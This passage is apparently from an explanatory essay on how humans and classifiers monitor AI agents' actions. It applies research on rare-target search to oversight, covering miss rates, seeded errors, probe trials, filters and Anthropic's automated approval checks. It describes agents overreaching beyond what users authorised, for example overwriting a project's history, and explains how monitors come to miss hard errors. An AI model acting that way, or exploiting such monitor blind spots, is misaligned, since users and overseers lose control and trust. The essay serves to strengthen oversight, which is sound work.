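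Epping and colleagues then trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them against the true diagnoses of new cells. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells, only slightly below the miss rate of the labels. Training apparently averaged out some of the errors, but most of the bias remained. When 20% of the labellers' test cells were cancerous, the networks trained on the corrected group averages had the lowest miss rate.

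The experiment is strong evidence that how a developer collects labels affects what a network misses. But the low miss rate after correction may not carry over to an agent's errors, because 20% is not very rare. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad, a process with a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate would flag 9 of them along with 300 harmless ones. The developer would also have to adjust β if the known errors were more common than the real ones. For instance, if 1% of the test actions are bad but only 0.1% of the agent's are, β is too high by about 2.3.

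### Training removes the errors that people catch

Training tends to leave behind the errors that are harder to spot, especially if the agent learns from the times the monitor stopped it, because it then gets the most correction on errors the monitor already catches.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions. The monitor catches 90% of the 80 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones, or 76 in total. If training then removes each kind in proportion to its catch rate, 8 easy errors and 16 hard ones remain. The monitor is as good as before at catching each kind, but now catches only 10.4 of the 24 on average, so the catch rate has fallen from 76% to 43%. Here is what happens if the developer repeats this:

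| Batch of 10,000 actions | Easy errors | Hard errors | Stops | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 76 | 76% |
| Second | 8 | 16 | 10.4 | 43% |
| Third | 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 24% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 10.2 | 2.1 | 21% |

Between the first and fourth batches, errors become about 10 times rarer, but stops become 36 times rarer. Missed errors still fall, from 24 to 8.

Real training won't follow this pattern exactly. If easy and hard errors have a common cause, fixing the easy ones may fix some of the hard ones too. But a method that imitates actions the monitor didn't stop would use 80% of the hard errors as examples to follow, so the number of hard errors might not fall at all.

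The low-prevalence effect can add to this selection of errors. If the monitor's criterion also rises by 0.5 after the first round of training, they catch 78% of easy errors instead of 90%, and 9% of hard ones instead of 20%. These are the overall catch rates:

| | Original mix of errors | Mix after one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Original criterion** | 76% | 43% |
| **Criterion higher by 0.5** | 64% | 32% |

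In this example, selection lowers the catch rate more than the low-prevalence effect does, but the reverse would be true if the change in criterion were larger or the difference between the two kinds of error were smaller. A developer can tell the two effects apart by giving the monitor comparable seeded errors of both kinds before and after training, at the same low rate. If the monitor catches the same share of each kind as before, the overall catch rate fell because of selection. If they catch a smaller share of each kind, the monitor has changed, though the cause could be fatigue or trust rather than the low-prevalence effect.

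### What a trainer can do with the approvals

The simplest precaution is to leave an action unlabelled when the monitor doesn't intervene, and to train the agent only on stops, corrections and actions that somebody has checked. This makes most sense when the catch rate is very low or unknown. The drawback is that the agent gets little information about what it should do instead.

Pronovost and colleagues propose a compromise called RIFT, which penalises interventions but otherwise keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour. In the spacecraft game, it succeeded 95% of the time even when the program missed 99% of its interventions. It works less well if the earlier behaviour contains little useful information about the task. It also does not discourage an error that the monitor never catches.

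If the developer knows the catch rate for each kind of error, they can give more weight to stops for the kinds that the monitor often misses. Each stop counts as 1 divided by the catch rate for that kind of error. In the first batch above, each of the 72 easy stops counts as 1.11 errors and each of the 4 hard stops as 5, which restores the true totals of 80 and 20. In the backup example, the penalty becomes 5 points instead of 1 when the catch rate is 20%. The agent then loses 0.7 points on average by skipping a backup, as it would if the monitor caught every case.

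If the developer is training a classifier, they should also correct for the missed errors among the approvals. For every hard stop, the approvals contain about four similar errors labelled harmless, so the developer can subtract the influence of four such examples for each hard stop and 0.11 for each easy stop. Across the batch, this cancels the 24 wrong labels on average.

Weighting becomes unreliable when the monitor stops few errors. By chance, the monitor could easily stop from 1 to 8 of the 20 hard errors, which would give a weighted total from 5 to 40. If it stops none of them, the total is zero. The catch rates also have to come from the current version of the agent.

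Approvals can have different weights too. A reasonable rule of thumb is to weight each one by the monitor's estimated catch rate for that kind of action at that point in the session. An approval then gets zero weight if the monitor would have approved a bad action anyway. If the catch rate falls from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 prompts, as it did among Anthropic's testers, later approvals would count less than a third as much as early ones. Giving every approval the same average weight would not help the agent tell harmless actions from bad ones.

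For rare and serious errors, it is probably better to relabel some of the approvals. In the first batch, 200 random checks of approved actions would find only about half an error on average. Saunders and colleagues looked for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person's label. If a similar classifier placed half of the missed errors among the 200 most suspicious approvals, a careful reviewer who checked those 200 could find up to 12 errors.

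However, the classifier learned from the monitor, so it will tend to miss the errors that the monitor always misses. The developer should therefore also relabel some random approvals and some high-risk ones, as in an audit. It helps to keep part of this relabelled sample out of training and test the agent or classifier on it, because a test on the original labels would reward a classifier for copying the monitor's misses.

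## Reducing misses when errors are rare

A developer can correct an estimate or a training set for the errors a monitor missed. Missing fewer errors is better, because by the time the developer makes the correction, the agent has already acted, for example by deleting a file or sending an email.

A remedy can lower the monitor's criterion, so that they step in on weaker evidence, or raise their d′, so that they tell good actions from bad ones more accurately. When errors are rare, lowering the criterion leads to many needless stops for each extra error caught. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad, and a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 misses half of them. This monitor also wrongly stops 62 harmless actions. To miss only 20% with the same d′, they would have to wrongly stop 486, about 140 more for each extra error caught. If their d′ rose to about 3.3 instead, they could miss 20% and still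 wrongly stop only 62.

### Slower searches and second searchers

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker, only one worked. The methods that failed included forcing people to answer more slowly, having two people search together, showing several targets in one picture and adding common targets to the search.

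Slowing people down probably fails because they don't have to use the extra time to search. A delay can prevent a hasty key press, which is why it helped in easy searches, but someone who has decided that nothing is there may just wait out the delay.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also had disappointing results. More than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that tracking people's eyes and showing them which parts of a picture they had skipped neither made searches more thorough nor reduced the low-prevalence effect. Showing half of the items at a time did not reduce it either. Filming people while they searched helped them find more targets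 overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. A developer might still want that improvement, since the aim is to miss fewer errors, whether or not the gap narrows.

The evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed. Becker and colleagues count the pairs in the 2007 study as a failure, but *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) counts them as a success. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a second reader reduced the number of cancers missed in mammograms. The two papers may disagree partly because they define success differently. A pair can find more targets than one person does and still miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. If each person misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. The real figure is higher because people tend to miss some of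 the same errors, and a second reader doubles the work.

The low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People often picked the real target when there was one, but they also had to pick something on trials without one. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

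Having a monitor pick the most suspicious action from each batch works like a quota, because they must flag a fixed share of actions. Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 has to pick one action out of every 20. If one of the 20 is bad, they will pick it about 72% of the time, however rare bad actions are overall. But they will also flag 500 out of every 10,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless. This could work if each flagged action then gets a conclusive test, such as running the command on a copy of the data. If the follow-up is another human judgement, the monitor may just dismiss the action they picked.

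### Bursts of frequent targets

The remedy that worked in 2007 was a short burst of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback after each answer. In the rest of the session, targets were rare and there was no feedback. People found more of the rare targets after the burst, but Peltier and Becker note that false alarms also increased, as we would expect if the searchers' criterion fell.

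Feedback usually strengthens the low-prevalence effect, but it helps when given only during the burst. Caruso and colleagues explain that people then use the burst to judge how common targets are and carry this expectation into the rest of the session. If they got feedback throughout, they would keep hearing that they were right to say "absent". *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, likewise found that feedback shifted people's criterion when matching and mismatching IDs were not equally common, and it advises against using feedback as a remedy.

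The benefit seems to hold for airport screeners. Scientific American reports that the newly trained screeners described earlier still did better after a burst, though practice could also explain this. The test covered only one set of bags after the burst, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

A burst of fifty practice requests, half of them bad, would take someone who monitors an agent about seven minutes, with five seconds for each request and three for feedback on it. The monitor could do the burst before starting work or halfway through the day.

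### Probe trials

In their 2026 experiments, Becker and colleagues tested whether the same cases would help if they were scattered through the session as probe trials instead. A probe trial contains a known target, and people are usually told where it was right after they answer. It resembles a seeded error but is meant to improve people's performance rather than measure it.

In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays. Some students also got a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Others got 50 probe displays, all with a T, at random points. Both groups found more of the real Ts with the extra displays than without them, and there was no detectable difference between the two methods. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer to answer "absent".

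The other experiments showed that probes help mainly with the kind of target they contain. In the last one, 81 people looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the real displays, but one was the target in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%.

| Target in the real displays | Found without probes | Found with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |
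| Both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |

The smaller gain, for the letter less common in the probes, could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, people did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. So if a developer's probes are all formatting mistakes, we shouldn't expect the monitor to get better at noticing deleted data.

Eye tracking suggests why. With probes, people missed 12.5% of targets because they never looked at them, down from 17.8%. They did not get reliably better at recognising the targets they looked at. Early in each search, they also looked more often at shapes that resembled the letter most common in the probes.

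Becker and colleagues think that probes may increase sensitivity, since people found more targets without raising more false alarms. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or the criterion. If only the criterion had changed in the last experiment, a false alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.6%, an increase of less than one false alarm per person, which would be easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence of a gain in sensitivity, because people who look in the right places can find more targets without lowering their standard of evidence.

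Half of the people in the last experiment got no feedback on the probes, but the probes' benefit was not reliably smaller for them. So the main benefit probably came from making targets more common. People with feedback found 75% of the targets overall, compared with 68% for those without it. This gap may not be due to feedback, because the averages include the displays without probes, where nobody got feedback, and the two groups may have differed to begin with.

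The experiments used one probe for every three real displays, which raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. Few companies would accept that many probes among an agent's actions. One per 100 actions is more realistic, but these experiments don't show how much probes that rare would help.

Some evidence comes from real workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, though. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Known cases could still be useful where a second reader is too expensive.

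### Feedback about misses, motivation and rewards

Telling people that they miss too much can also make them miss less, even if the feedback is false. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. Another group read that they were missing about 16%, and a third got no feedback.

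The group given bad news missed far fewer cancers than the group without feedback, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. But it also flagged many more healthy images, and its d′ did not change detectably, so the message mainly lowered the group's criterion. The good news had no detectable effect.

Kunar and colleagues then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by telling people that they were making too many of both kinds of error. False alarms still rose and misses no longer fell reliably, so this was worse than telling them nothing.

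Appeals to motivation gave less consistent results. People who signed a pledge to do their best found more Ts among Ls, and their d′ increased. The same pledge made no difference when people searched mammograms. In another experiment, people missed fewer cancers after reading that their work might help save lives than after reading a neutral text. Their criterion fell, but their false alarms did not rise detectably.

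These results are hard to reconcile. The pledge also stated that finding rare targets was important and gave cancer as an example, yet it didn't improve detection in the mammograms. Each group had only 20 people, so the benefit of the longer message could be partly luck. Explaining to monitors why their work matters takes almost no effort, but a developer shouldn't count on it to lower the miss rate.

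If errors became ten times rarer, the reward for catching one would have to become about ten times larger, relative to the penalty for a needless stop, to offset the change.

Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested whether larger rewards for rarer targets reduce misses. People searched for three targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the targets that appeared. They responded faster to the rarest target and missed it less often in an experiment where it was worth the most, at 7 points, than in one where every correct answer was worth 2 points. With the larger reward, they still missed it more often than the most common target.

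This evidence is modest because the comparison was exploratory and involved two separate experiments with 36 people each. People also had to answer within a second to earn points, which does little to encourage a careful search. Hadjipanayi and colleagues analysed misses and response times rather than d′ and the criterion, so their results don't show which of the two changed. They describe earlier single-target experiments in which rewards removed the effect.

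Paying monitors for each stop would encourage them to stop everything. A developer can pay only for decisions whose right answer it knows, such as those about seeded errors, and it should include harmless cases so that monitors earn less when they stop the agent needlessly.

### Misleading the monitor

The experiments on false feedback suggest that a developer could reduce misses by telling monitors that the agent makes many more errors than it does, or that they miss more errors than they do.

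Telling the monitor that errors are more common than they are probably wouldn't work for long. Suppose the developer says that 5% of the agent's actions are bad when the true figure is 0.1%, and the monitor would catch 70% of bad actions. If the claim were true, fewer than one in 1,000 days of 200 actions would pass without the monitor finding a bad one. At the true rate, most days will pass this way, so an attentive monitor will soon stop believing the claim. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* also notes that expectations affect searches differently when they come from experience rather than instructions. The monitor's daily experience may well outweigh the developer's claim.

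Kunar and colleagues chose plausible error rates, and they say it is unknown whether people would believe more extreme ones. Their participants also searched only 500 images. Those who got the bad news rated their own effort at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for those who got the good news, so morale may suffer over months of work.

Deception is also hard to justify when monitors are responsible for their decisions. They need to know how reliable the agent is so they can decide how much evidence to ask for. If they discover that the developer lied about this, they may ignore a true warning later.

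Developers can raise monitors' expectation of errors without deceiving them by planting errors openly. The developer can tell monitors that about one action in 100 contains a planted error, without saying which ones. Because this makes bad actions more common, the monitors' expectation is correct and their daily experience confirms it. The developer can also tell monitors what share of the planted errors they missed, which needs no exaggeration if the share is as high as 40%.

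### Letting software choose what the person sees

Software can also raise prevalence by passing only suspicious actions to the human monitor. Suppose a filter passes on 90% of bad actions and 5% of harmless ones. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad, the monitor sees 9 bad actions and about 500 harmless ones, which raises prevalence from 0.1% to 1.8%. The monitor could also spend about 20 times as long on each action without working more hours.

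Whatever the true prevalence, this filter multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.9/0.05, or 18:

| True prevalence | Actions the person sees per 10,000 | Prevalence the person sees | Bad actions the filter drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 509 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 501 | 0.18% | 0.1 |

As the agent improves, errors become rare in the filtered actions too. The developer then has to make the filter stricter or accept that the low-prevalence effect will return.

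The filter helps only if it raises the person's catch rate enough to make up for the bad actions it misses. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the person catches 50% of bad actions at 0.1% prevalence and 70% at 1%. On the same curve, they would catch about 75% at 1.8%. Together, the filter and the person would catch about 6.7 of the 10 bad actions, compared with 5 for the person alone. With a filter that catches only 60% of bad actions, they would catch 4.3, fewer than the person alone.

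Even the better filter may help less than this, because the harmless actions it passes to the person are the ones that look bad. The person's d′ will be lower for these than for a random mix, especially if they rely on the same cues as the filter. The person should use the time they save to gather evidence that the filter doesn't have, for example by running a test or asking the user what they wanted.

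In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. To divide the cases well, the developer needs to know the person's error rates, but dividing the cases changes those rates, so earlier measurements become out of date. For someone with a d′ of 2.5, a rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 1.8% lowers the best criterion by about 1.2. If the system becomes so selective that nearly every case it passes on is bad, the person may become too ready to stop harmless actions, like the people who searched bags when 98% of them contained a target.

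The developer can check both the filter and the person with seeded errors. Errors seeded before the filter measure the share that the whole system catches, and errors seeded after it measure the share that the person catches.

Nobody sees the bad actions that the filter misses unless someone audits the actions it doesn't pass on. In the example with 0.1% prevalence, about 9,490 actions never reach the person, and the log should not record them as approved by a person. Only one of them is bad, so a small random audit will almost certainly miss it. The audit is still worthwhile because it could reveal that the filter is much worse than the developer thought.

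Software can instead highlight suspicious cases and leave the others visible, but this can make people less likely to notice errors it doesn't highlight. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that when software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, people were more likely to misjudge a mass outside the marked area.

### Automated approval

Developers can also let software make most of the decisions. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code's automated check. A fast classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower one then reasons about only the actions the first one flagged. Many routine actions, such as reading files, skip both.

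Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both classifiers | 0.4% | 17% |

These rates imply a d′ of about 2.9 for the first classifier and 3.6 for both together. So adding the second classifier improves sensitivity and also raises the system's threshold for blocking. The first classifier performs much like the filter in the example above, and a developer could in principle pair it with a person instead of a second classifier.

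The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The true figure could also be higher because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

If 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad and these rates apply, then out of 10,000 actions the system would block about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 40 harmless ones. A person facing five needless stops for every useful one might become reluctant to intervene. In this system, a needless block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent gets an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

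The classifier doesn't get tired or come to expect few errors after weeks of harmless actions, so it should be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than a person. It can still miss a larger share of errors if those that remain as the agent improves are harder to recognise.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so asking them could prevent many of these errors. Asking is best reserved for actions that are hard to undo and that the user hasn't clearly requested, because otherwise users would again face a stream of routine prompts.

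Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its classifier did, but they were approving commands one after another. Anthropic says the automated check is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Switching to it could weaken oversight for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Choosing a remedy

For a fast stream of small approvals, such as 1,000 commands a day, a developer should usually start with an automated check, because few people will read that many requests carefully and most mistakes are easy to reverse. The human monitor should see only the uncertain or risky cases, mixed with seeded errors they have been told to expect. The seeded errors should cover every serious kind of error, because they do little to help monitors catch kinds that aren't included. It is also worth giving the monitor a few seconds to take back an approval,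 since Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses are hasty answers that people can correct themselves. Pledges and long compulsory delays are less promising.

When there are only a few consequential decisions, such as five plans a day that affect a production database, a filter saves little time and could drop the one plan with an error. A second, independent reviewer adds only five reviews a day. It may help to have one reviewer look for data loss and the other for leaks. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for a different type.

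Scattering seeded errors among the real plans is less practical here, because at five plans a day, one seed per 100 plans would appear only about once a month. A better way to remind reviewers what errors look like is to show them a short burst of known good and bad plans before the review. This will probably make them quicker to object, but with so few plans, an occasional needless objection does little harm.
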